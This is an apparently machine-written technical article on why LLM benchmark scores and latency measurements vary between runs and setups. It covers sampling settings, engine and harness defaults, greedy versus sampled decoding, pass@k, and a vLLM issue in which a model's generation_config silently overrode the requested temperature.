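# Nondeterminism in LLM evaluation: how decoding settings and software defaults change benchmark and latency results

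## How a model's output and its timing are produced

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Evaluators give it a set of questions, score its answers and often time them. Nondeterminism in LLM evaluation is variation in the answers, scores or response times when the same model gets the same questions again. Part of that variation comes from settings that introduce random choices, and part comes from arithmetic. Differences between two evaluators' software settings can cause similar-looking variation, although they are not random. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer.

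An inference engine loads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), accepts requests, runs the computation and returns text. Examples include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and Hugging Face's transformers library. An engine has a default for nearly every setting described below, which is the value it uses when the evaluator doesn't specify one.

### From a question to tokens

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The engine or the evaluator's own script first wraps it in a prompt template, which adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start, and sometimes puts standing instructions in front. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that all models of this kind, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens, so a conversation has to be converted into one. The template should already contain the special tokens the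 model needs, but some tokenizers add their own as well, and Hugging Face warns that the duplicates hurt the model's performance.

The tokenizer then splits the wrapped text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, as Modular's *How does an LLM work?* explains, and each model has its own tokenizer. The same question might therefore be 12 tokens for one model and 15 for another, which affects any speed measured in tokens. Pan and Li (2025) describe the conversion as deterministic in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*.

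A multimodal model, one that accepts pictures as well as text, also needs an image processor. This resizes the picture and normalizes its pixel values to match the model's training images. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the settings for this are in a file named preprocessor_config.json, which comes with the model. The number of token positions the picture takes up in the input can also be a setting. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, the server program of llama.cpp, lists a minimum and a maximum number of tokens per image for models that handle varying resolutions.

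### Prefill and decode

The engine now runs the model on the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. At every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. These are used to process later tokens, so the engine keeps them in memory as the KV cache. Prefill ends with the logits for the next position, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens (Park, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Qrita*).

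The engine chooses one token from the logits, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next logits. This loop is called decode. Pan and Li write one step as $x_{i+1} = \text{LLM}(x_1 \ldots x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has produced. If two runs differ at one token, their inputs differ from that point on, and the rest of their answers can differ too.

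The loop normally runs until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, as *Etalon* (2024) describes. It ends sooner if the output reaches a set maximum number of tokens (the length limit) or contains a chosen string (the stop sequence). Modular's *LLM inference parameters* points out that a low limit cuts responses off and that a stop sequence can truncate a valid answer if the string occurs inside it. In a mathematics test, either kind of truncation may leave correct working with no final answer, which most scoring scripts count as wrong.

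Prefill is a large matrix computation that keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas each decode step reads all the weights from memory to produce a single token, so memory speed limits decoding. The KV cache adds to the demand on memory. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) calculates the cache's size for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per value, the keys and values together take 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token, so a 4,096-token prompt takes 512 MiB.

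### Choosing a token

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With logits $z_i$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, because it divides every logit by the same positive number.

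Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. "Temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding, because the formula itself would divide by zero. vLLM uses greedy decoding for any temperature below 0.00001. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a filter has removed the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p under the name nucleus sampling. After either filter, the engine divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

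Top-k and top-p sampling behave differently because the shape of the next-token distribution varies. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, so a small k excludes good tokens when many are plausible, and a large k admits bad ones when only one or two are. Rescaling then raises the probabilities of those bad tokens. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) name greedy decoding and top-p sampling as the two configurations evaluators commonly use.

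Suppose the reply so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the sums short, the vocabulary has only five tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | T = 1 with top-k = 2 | T = 1 with top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 2 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 8.6% | 1.6% | removed | 9.0% |
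| Perth | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | removed | removed |
| Hobart | −1 | 1.2% | 0.03% | removed | removed |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the five logits sum to 31.56, and Canberra's probability is 20.09 / 31.56, or 63.6%. Temperature 0.5 doubles every logit before the same calculation. With top-p = 0.9 at temperature 1, Canberra and Sydney together have only 87% of the probability, so Melbourne is also kept, which brings the total to almost 96%. Greedy decoding picks Canberra every time. The decision margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 3 − 2 = 1. The larger the margin, the larger the disturbance to the logits needed to change the greedy choice.

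These settings do not fully determine the result, because engines apply them in different orders. vLLM applies temperature before top-k and top-p. According to Debian's manual page, llama.cpp applies temperature last by default. With temperature 0.5, top-p = 0.9 and every other filter off, the order determines whether Melbourne can be chosen. If temperature comes first, Canberra and Sydney together hold 98% of the probability, so top-p removes Melbourne. If temperature comes last, top-p uses the probabilities in the T = 1 column and keeps Melbourne, which has a 1.6% chance after rescaling. That chance is small for one token, but a long answer involves thousands of draws.

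Top-k and top-p can also interact. vLLM applies top-k first, then computes top-p over the remaining tokens. FlashInfer, a library of routines for graphics processors (GPUs), uses the same order by default but offers a "joint" mode that applies both filters at once. With k = 3, p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the sequential order first rescales the three leading cities to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Canberra and Sydney then total 91%, above the 90% threshold, so top-p removes Melbourne. In joint mode, top-p uses the full distribution, where Canberra and Sydney total only 87%, so Melbourne stays.

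Some engines also adjust the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (2019), a paper on controllable text generation, proposed this repetition penalty as a way to stop models from looping. As Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, sets out, the common version takes a penalty θ and changes the logit $z$ of each token already seen:

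$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z \cdot \theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Setting θ to 1 turns the penalty off. vLLM applies the penalty before selecting the highest logit, so it can change greedy output too. If Canberra is the only one of the five cities that appeared earlier, θ = 1.3 lowers its logit from 3 to 2.31, which is still higher than Sydney's. At θ = 1.6, Canberra's logit falls to 1.88 and the greedy answer becomes Sydney.

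The same θ also has a stronger effect on some models than on others, which Hollows attributes to where zero falls on the logit scale. Adding 10 to all five logits leaves every probability in the table unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But θ = 1.3 would then cut Canberra's logit from 13 to 10, well below Sydney's 12. Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem because they subtract an amount from the logit instead of scaling it.

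A random seed initializes the random number generator used in sampled decoding, and the same seed produces the same series of random numbers. The seed does not affect the token probabilities, so if those change, the same random number can select a different token. A request can also receive different random numbers under the same seed. In FlashInfer, for example, they also depend on the request's position in the batch.

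### Batches and measures of time

Reading all the weights to produce one token for one user would waste most of a GPU's capacity. Engines therefore process requests in batches, and the requests in a batch share each pass through the model. *SiFAR* (2026) notes that batching increases the system's total output but makes each user wait longer. A scheduler decides which requests go together. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes request-level scheduling, in which a batch runs to the end without interruption, from iteration-level scheduling, in which the scheduler can change the batch at every token. Under iteration-level scheduling, a request may be batched with different requests at its tenth token than at its first, and an evaluator using a shared server cannot control which ones.

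Two measures describe how long one request takes. If the client sends it at time $s$ and its $n$ output tokens arrive at times $c_0, \ldots, c_{n-1}$, then Anwar and Keshvadi define time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT) as

$$\text{TTFT} = c_0 - s, \qquad \text{TPOT} = \frac{c_{n-1} - c_0}{n-1} \quad (n \ge 2)$$

If the first token of a response arrives after 0.4 seconds and the 101st arrives after 2.4 seconds, the TTFT is 0.4 seconds and the TPOT is 20 milliseconds.

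Definitions of TTFT vary. *DistServe* (2024) describes it as the duration of prefill, while Anwar and Keshvadi include the time a request spends waiting before prefill begins. The two definitions give nearly the same value on an idle machine but can differ greatly on a busy one. TPOT is an average, so it hides pauses. *Etalon* distinguishes it from the time between tokens, which is the delay before each individual token. A response with 99 gaps of 10 milliseconds and one of 1.01 seconds has the same 20-millisecond TPOT as a response with even gaps, though a reader would notice the long pause.

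Throughput measures how much work the whole system completes per unit of time. *DistServe* counts tokens generated per second across all users, whereas Anwar and Keshvadi count completed requests per second. Converting between them requires the average answer length.

### Four kinds of variation

Requested randomness is the variation that sampled decoding is meant to produce. At temperature 1, an evaluator who runs the example twice without fixing a seed may get Canberra the first time and Sydney the second. The software is working correctly in both cases, and the table lists the probability of each answer.

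Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations, which adds numerical noise that the evaluator did not request. Among the usual formats, FP32 keeps the most digits, FP16 fewer and BF16 the fewest. Suppose an evaluator uses greedy decoding and two tokens have almost equal logits. On a second run, the request may be batched with different requests, which can make the engine add the same numbers in a different order. The last digits may then round differently, giving the other token the higher logit and changing the output.

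A configuration shift is a systematic difference between two setups. For example, if one team caps answers at 500 tokens and another at 5,000, the first team's model loses marks on every problem that needs a longer answer. Repeating the runs does not remove this gap, and neither team can detect it from its own scores, which may be stable.

Timing noise can change how long a response takes without changing its text. For example, a prompt might return the same tokens in the morning and afternoon, but with a TTFT of 0.3 seconds in the morning and 0.9 seconds in the afternoon because the later request queued behind one containing a very long document. Configuration also affects timing, and two engines with different batching rules can differ in speed on every run.

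Requested randomness, numerical noise and timing noise all appear as rerun noise, meaning differences between repeated runs of one fixed configuration. An evaluator can therefore estimate their size by repeating the test. The same cause can affect more than one of them. For example, heavier traffic on a shared server increases latency by lengthening the queue, and it also changes which requests share a batch, which may change the answers even under greedy decoding.

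## Choosing between greedy and sampled decoding

An evaluator has to choose between greedy decoding, which always takes the model's highest-scoring token, and sampled decoding, which draws tokens at random. Greedy decoding takes less compute because, without random draws, one run per question is enough, although numerical noise can still change some answers between runs. Sampled decoding needs several runs to get a stable average score, but it matches how most people use chat models, and developers commonly train and test reasoning models on sampled answers.

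Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. Once a text repeats a phrase, the model tends to assign the highest probability to another repeat, and a decoder that always takes the top token keeps repeating it. Some reasoning models get stuck this way partway through a long chain of thought. The output then runs to the length limit, and the scoring script marks it wrong. Sampling can break the loop because it may draw a different token at any step.

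The two methods also measure different things. In the earlier example, greedy decoding outputs Canberra every time and scores 100% on that question, while sampling at temperature 1 scores 63.6% on average. If the question instead asked for Australia's largest city and the model produced the same five logits, the right answer would be Sydney, so greedy decoding would score 0% and sampling would average 23.4%. When the model's probability is split among several answers, greedy decoding turns the question into a certain pass or fail. Over a whole benchmark, these differences may cancel out or change the score.

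### The gap on models from 2024

Song and colleagues compared greedy and sampled decoding on GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and then 16 to 128 times at temperature 1 and top-p 1, so no filter removed unlikely tokens. The table shows the gap between the two scores, averaged over the seven models, with positive values where greedy decoding scored higher.

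| Benchmark | Task | Sampled runs | Average gap (points) | Range over models | Standard deviation between sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 programming problems | 128 | +15.8 | +5.5 to +26.7 | 2.5 to 4.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult technical requests | 16 | +3.9 | −0.1 to +7.6 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 128 | +3.8 | +0.7 to +11.5 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple choice | 32 | +0.9 | −2.9 to +2.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
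| MixEval | Short answers | 16 | +0.7 | −0.2 to +2.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests | 16 | −0.4 | −2.4 to +2.4 | 0.8 to 2.5 |

Sampling lowered scores most on code and hardly changed them on tasks with short or fixed answers. On a seventh benchmark, WildBench, which consists of requests from real users, greedy decoding scored 1.5 to 8.9 points higher than sampling for the three models with published scores. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling also reversed the order of two models on Arena-Hard. Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed it 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

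AlpacaEval was the exception, with six of the seven models scoring higher when sampled. Song and colleagues suggest that its requests are easier and that half of them ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging. However, only Llama-3-8B gained much, at 2.4 points. The other five gained a point or less, which is roughly at or below the standard deviation between runs.

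These results compare greedy decoding with an unusually loose form of sampling, so they provide little evidence about the gap at milder settings. When Song and colleagues varied the temperature on Llama-3-8B, multiple-choice scores barely moved and AlpacaEval scores rose slightly with temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, the model could hardly solve the mathematics and programming problems but still handled open-ended requests fairly well.

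### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in that comparison, lost only 0.7 points on GSM8K when sampled, so the choice may no longer matter for stronger models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, tested this on five recent models. It compared one run at temperature 0 with the average of three runs at each model's default temperature, using 600 items per task in six languages.

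They ran an equivalence test because failing to find a difference does not show that two settings agree. Two settings pass the test only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within a chosen margin, here 5% of the scale in either direction. Four of the five models passed on each task. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on grammar, where its accuracy was 3.4 points lower at the default temperature, and Qwen 3.6 Max failed on translation, where its score was lower by 4.0% of the scale.

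A model can pass the test even when temperature affects its score. Grok 4.3 lost 3.3% of the scale on translation at its default temperature, with an interval from 2.0% to 4.6%. The interval excludes zero but fits within the 5% margin, so Grok passed. Three of the ten comparisons have intervals that exclude zero, and in all three the model scored lower at its default temperature. A 5% margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is usable, but too wide for ranking models two points apart.

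The choice of metric can also matter. On grammar, Qwen's accuracy was 1.9 points higher at the default temperature, which was within the margin. Its Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose by 0.068, but the interval for that rise extended beyond the wider margin of 0.10 that Burkert and colleagues allowed for this measure. *M-GATE* also requires only short answers, either a single word or a translated sentence or two, so the result may not carry over to code or long mathematical solutions, where the 2024 gaps were largest.

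Model rankings may change less with temperature than scores do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of defensible choices that reflect different cultural values, and ran 11 of the models at a second temperature. Those 11 kept the same rank order at both temperatures. The items have no right answer, so the finding applies to stated preferences, not accuracy.

Results for multimodal models are less reassuring. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested five small vision-language models at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0 on whether a picture contained private information and, if so, what kind. DeepSeek-VL did better at 0.1, and its score for naming the kind of information fell from 20% to 12% at 1.0. Llama 3.2 did substantially better at 1.0 on part of the work, but its score for naming the kind of information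 fell from 27% to 21%. Qwen2.5-VL's results did not change with temperature, and those of the other two models fluctuated without a pattern.

Part of that effect comes from the scoring. Tsaprazlis and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs, which changed nothing at temperature 0.1 because the runs were identical. At 1.0 the models named different categories in different runs, and a correct category that appeared only once lost the vote. Averaging the scores over the runs would have given credit for it. They also published the better of the two temperatures for each model, which favors models whose scores fluctuate. Evaluators who tune the temperature should use questions that are not in the test.

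### Whether lowering the temperature reduces noise

Evaluators often choose a low temperature because it makes scores more stable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. The argument treats a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Let $x$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. With $K$ sampled answers per question, each scored 0 or 1, the variance that each question contributes is

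$$\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}$$

The term $\text{Var}(x)$ reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and only adding questions can reduce its effect on the final score. The term $E[x(1-x)]$ comes from randomly sampling answers, and averaging more answers per question reduces its effect.

Miller considers two cases of a true/false test with one-token answers. At temperature 1, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in case A, and between 1/3 and 1 in case B. Greedy decoding rounds $x$ to 1 if it is above one half and to 0 otherwise. The table adds the variance of a single run and of the average of four answers to Miller's figures.

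| | A, temperature 1 | A, greedy | B, temperature 1 | B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Variance between questions | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.188 |
| Variance from random draws | 0.167 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Total, one answer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| Total, four answers averaged | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.188 |

In case A, greedy decoding removes the variance from random draws but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance of a single run is unchanged. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points either way. Sampling four answers per question would reduce it to 1.8 points, while repeating the greedy run would not reduce it. In case B, a single greedy run is slightly more precise than a single sampled run, but its expected score is 8.3 points higher, so the two runs estimate different quantities.

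When scores are 0 or 1 and the average score is $\mu$, the total variance for one answer per question is $\mu(1-\mu)$. Temperature can change that total only by changing the average score, so greedy decoding doesn't by itself make a single run more or less precise.

The rule covers one model at a time. When two models answer the same questions, the noise in their difference also depends on how far the same questions are hard for both, so it has to be measured. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this noise for pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of it came from the random draws at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total stayed about the same, as Miller's argument would suggest. Wang reports that chain-of-thought answers did not follow this pattern and that more data is needed on them.

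Chains of thought also violate an assumption of Miller's simplified model, that greedy decoding picks the most likely answer. The assumption holds when the answer is one token. In a long answer, greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the answer the model reaches most often. Song and colleagues describe a GSM8K question about how many of ten karate classes a boy can miss before the cost of each class he attends exceeds $10. Qwen2-7B gave a wrong answer in 89% of 128 samples, so Miller's model would predict a wrong greedy answer too. Greedy decoding instead returned the correct answer, 4, but its working was faulty, since it subtracted a price of $6 from 10 and called the result a number of classes.

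Miller's objection also does not apply when the evaluator cares only about the specific questions being tested. A company that checks the same 300 support questions after every software update is not estimating performance on a wider pool, so variance between questions is irrelevant, and greedy decoding removes the noise that would obscure a change. For claims about general ability, Miller recommends two other ways to reduce noise. If the answer is a single token and the engine exposes probabilities, the evaluator can record the probability of the correct token, which removes the random draws without changing the expected score. In case A, this cuts the variance from 0.250 to 0.083. Otherwise, the evaluator can average several sampled answers.

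### What top-k, top-p and min-p do to scores

An evaluator who samples must also set the top-k and top-p filters. These move a sampled score toward the greedy one, and top-k = 1 is greedy decoding. In the five-city example, top-k = 2 makes both Canberra and Sydney more likely and rules out Melbourne. A filter therefore makes the right token more likely on questions where it keeps that token, and makes a correct answer impossible on the rest.

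Even very unlikely tokens matter in a long answer. Suppose the tokens that would break a program together have 0.1% of the probability at each step. Unfiltered sampling then produces a 300-token program without any of them only 74% of the time. A filter that removes them raises this to 100%. This may partly explain why unfiltered sampling lowered the 2024 models' HumanEval scores so much.

Raising the temperature weakens top-p when the engine applies temperature first. In the same example, top-p = 0.9 keeps three cities at temperature 1 and four at temperature 2. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) tested common filters on mathematics and science questions at rising temperatures. With either top-k = 20 or top-p = 0.9, accuracy fell sharply and approached zero at temperature 10. Ordinary evaluations don't use a temperature that high, and the paper promotes its own filter, but the direction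 of the effect follows from the arithmetic.

A newer filter, min-p, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With min-p = 0.1, that fraction is a tenth. In the example at temperature 1, the threshold is 6.4%, so Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne remain. Like top-p, min-p keeps fewer tokens when one token is much more likely than the rest. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), the paper that introduced min-p, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures, and cited human ratings in support.

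*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes this. It reanalyzes the second human study by the inventors of min-p and finds no advantage in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Min-p did beat the other methods in some conditions at temperatures 2 and 3, but its quality and diversity ratings there were both lower than at milder settings, so a user who wants good text would not choose those conditions. The top-p baselines also changed between the two human studies, from 0.1 and 0.9 in the first to 0.9 and 0.95 in the second. At top-p = 0.1, if the most likely token has a probability of at least 10%, it is the only one kept, so that baseline was close to greedy decoding and was bound to look less diverse.

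The reanalysis is the more convincing of the two because it compares min-p with the other methods' best results, not only with their results at the same high temperature. The dispute matters little for benchmark scores, because min-p's claimed benefit appears at temperatures where accuracy on reasoning tasks is already falling. Ding and colleagues found that min-p also collapsed at extreme temperatures. An evaluator has no reason to add min-p unless the developer recommends it or the deployed product uses it.

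### Settings that developers recommend

Developers of reasoning models often publish recommended sampling settings. In the model card for Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for the thinking mode, and warns that greedy decoding in this mode can lead to worse results and endless repetition. In the model card for R1 (2025), DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, also to prevent endless repetition. These recommendations are specific to a release and mode, so an evaluator needs the card for the exact version under test.

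Evaluators who follow each developer's advice run different models under different settings. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) did this with 12 models on *EduArt*, an art-history benchmark with text and pictures. They ran the Claude and open-weight models at temperature 0 and the Gemini models at 1, citing reports that lower values degrade Gemini's output. The GPT-5 models ran at the default of 1 because their API does not let users change the temperature. Each model answered each question once per prompt condition.

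Running each model roughly as its developer intended is a fair way to choose which one a museum should use today. It gives weaker evidence that one model has more knowledge of art history than another, because decoding may account for part of any gap in scores. Each model was also run only once, which matters more for Gemini and GPT, whose scores are single random draws, than for Claude, whose scores would be nearly the same on a second run. Averaging several runs for the sampled models would have corrected this imbalance.

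Using the same temperature for every model can favor those that perform well at that temperature, even though it looks more even-handed. Running every model at temperature 0, for example, would lower the score of a model that loops under greedy decoding, a fault that users who follow the developer's advice would never see.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Programming benchmarks usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers passes the tests. If each sampled answer to a question is correct with probability $p$, then

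$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is the average score of a single sampled answer. Many reports also use pass@1 for the score of one greedy run, and the two scores can differ widely. In experiments by Song and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% on HumanEval with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling.

The best temperature depends on $k$. For example, a test could consist of the two questions about Australia, both with the logits given earlier. The right answer is Canberra for one question and Sydney for the other.

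| | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50.0% | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Pass@10 | 50.0% | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Greedy decoding is best when a model gets one attempt at a problem, but worst when it gets ten, because all ten attempts give the same answer. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the answers more varied. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, saw the same pattern in a small code model, whose best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

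To estimate pass@k, evaluators draw $n$ answers, at least as many as $k$, and count the number $c$ that pass. Inserting $c/n$ for $p$ in the formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 10 answers, pass@5 comes to 77.8%, whereas the simple formula gives 67.2%.

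Pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer afterwards. In Wang's example, model A has a 10% chance of answering any question correctly, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average accuracy, but with many attempts and a reliable checker, such as a proof checker, A eventually solves everything while B stays at 50%. Wang concludes that pass@k with a large $k$ is the more meaningful measure when such a checker exists.

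A high pass@k can overstate a model's practical accuracy when there is no checker to pick out the correct answer. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B could beat GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval if an oracle picked the best of its sampled answers. The MMLU result means little because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence because Llama-3-8B could still beat GPT-4-Turbo when the oracle was replaced by a reward model, which scores answers without seeing the solution, choosing from eight samples.

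Repeated sampling can also find rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time will usually look safe under greedy decoding, but 300 sampled answers have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

### A rule by purpose

The decision depends mainly on what the score is for.

| Purpose | Decoding |
|---|---|
| Predict how a product will perform | The product's own settings, averaged over several runs |
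| Choose between models from different developers | Each developer's recommended settings, averaged over several runs |
| Detect whether an update changed a model on a fixed set of questions | Greedy, unless the model loops |
| Score one-token answers when probabilities are available | The probability of the correct token at temperature 1, with no sampling |
| Get a rough score from a single run | Greedy for models that answer directly, recommended sampling for reasoning models |
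| Measure pass@k or search for rare failures | Sampling, with the temperature tuned for that $k$ on separate questions |

If two purposes conflict, or a developer gives no advice, the evaluator can run a few hundred questions with both greedy and sampled decoding before starting the full benchmark, as Burkert and colleagues did. The margin in that check should be smaller than the differences the benchmark is meant to detect.

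## Finding and overriding software defaults

An evaluator who sets only the temperature has specified one of a dozen or more settings. The engine fills in the rest without warning, including top-p, top-k, penalties, the length limit and the prompt template. These defaults differ between engines, between models and sometimes between two ways of calling the same engine. Two evaluators who both report "temperature 0.6" can therefore get different scores, even if each score is stable from run to run.

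### The order of precedence

The evaluator's own value for a setting takes priority. If there is none, several engines read the value from generation_config.json, a file that developers publish alongside the weights. If the file omits the setting too, the engine uses its built-in default. Modular documents this order for its own engine, and the vLLM and SGLang servers follow it unless they are launched with an option to ignore the file. That option is `--generation-config vllm` in vLLM and, according to SGLang's *sampling params*, `--sampling-defaults openai` in SGLang.

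The order applies to each setting separately, so an evaluator who changes only the temperature still gets the file's top-p and top-k. When the file is active, vLLM's `--override-generation-config` option also replaces only the values the evaluator specifies and keeps the rest of the file.

Two vLLM rules are exceptions to this order. If the model's file sets max_new_tokens, vLLM caps every request to that server at that value, and a client cannot raise the cap. At temperature 0, vLLM turns off top-p, top-k and min-p wherever they were set but keeps any repetition penalty, so greedy decoding can still include a penalty that the evaluator never chose.

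A harness, the program that sends benchmark questions to the engine and scores the answers, has its own defaults. The engine treats these the same as values set by the evaluator, so they also override the model's file. In 2025 versions of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used harness for text models, the defaults were greedy decoding and a limit of 256 new tokens, unless the task's configuration set something else. That limit is enough for a short answer but cuts off most chains of thought. VLMEvalKit, a harness for multimodal models, has separate settings for each model family. Its 2025 code for the Qwen2-VL family set temperature to 0.01, top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1, which amounts to greedy decoding. Any setting the harness does not send still comes from the model's file or the engine.

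### One unspecified request in five engines

The last column of the table applies each engine's defaults to the five-city logits used earlier for the question about Australia's capital. These defaults apply when the evaluator specifies no settings and the model has no generation_config.json.

| Engine | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Min-p | Repetition penalty | Chance of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
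| transformers | greedy | unused | unused | unused | 1.0 | 100% |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | off | 0 | 1.0 | 63.6% |
| SGLang | 1.0 | 1.0 | off | 0 | 1.0 | 63.6% |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 1.1 | 73.1% or 77.7% |

The vLLM and SGLang rows follow those engines' current documentation. When generation starts, the transformers library fills empty fields from a built-in list of defaults, which has sampling turned off, according to its source file *configuration utils*. Ollama gives "Canberra" a probability of 73.1% if it applies temperature after the filters and 77.7% if it applies temperature before them.

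The llama.cpp row is less certain because third-party lists of its defaults differ. The *provider api reference* for llama-cpp-agent, a client library, gives the values in the table. The *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025), also the source for the Ollama row, gives llama.cpp a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1. Both sets of values keep the same three cities here, but they would differ on other distributions. The evaluator should check the defaults of the installed version, which its `--help` option prints.

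Even engines that use the same *generation config* can decode differently. One config on Hugging Face sets temperature 0.15, top-p 0.75, top-k 50 and min-p 0.06, but does not set do_sample, the switch that turns sampling on in transformers. With do_sample unset, transformers decodes greedily and ignores the other four values. vLLM has no such switch, so it samples at temperature 0.15.

The scope of a setting can also differ between inference engines. In vLLM, the repetition penalty covers tokens in both the prompt and the answer, while SGLang's documentation mentions only previously generated tokens. This matters when the model has to copy text from the prompt, such as the total on an invoice, because a penalty that includes the prompt lowers the scores of the correct tokens.

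### The Qwen2.5-VL case

A model's file can also cancel a setting that the evaluator did specify. In March 2025, SorenNumind reported sending random ten-character strings to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, at temperature 10 (*Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*, vLLM GitHub issue 15241). With vLLM 0.7, the model had produced gibberish up to the 1,000-token limit, as expected at that temperature. With versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1, regardless of temperature, it replied sensibly that the string did not appear to mean anything.

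The maintainers saw no problem with Llama or with the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. One of them, ywang96, found that vLLM had started loading each model's `generation_config.json` by default, and that Qwen2.5-VL's file set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. A top-k of 1 makes decoding greedy at any temperature. Launching the server with `--generation-config vllm` fixed the problem, and the maintainers closed the issue, attributing it to a changed default rather than a bug.

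The case was harder to diagnose because ywang96's first test, which called vLLM from a Python script without a server, did produce gibberish at temperature 10. Another maintainer, hmellor, explained that passing any sampling settings in a script replaces all the defaults, whereas the server uses defaults for whichever settings are missing. FuriosaAI's *SamplingParams class* describes the same difference in another engine.

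The table shows what happens when an evaluator sets only the temperature, to 0.7. The file values come from nbeerbower's *Dumpling-Qwen2.5-VL-7B / generation_config.json*, which belongs to a fine-tuned version of the model. Its top-k and top-p are the same as the original's.

| Setting | Model's file | Used by the server | Used by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Top-k | 1 | 1 | off |
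| Top-p | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |

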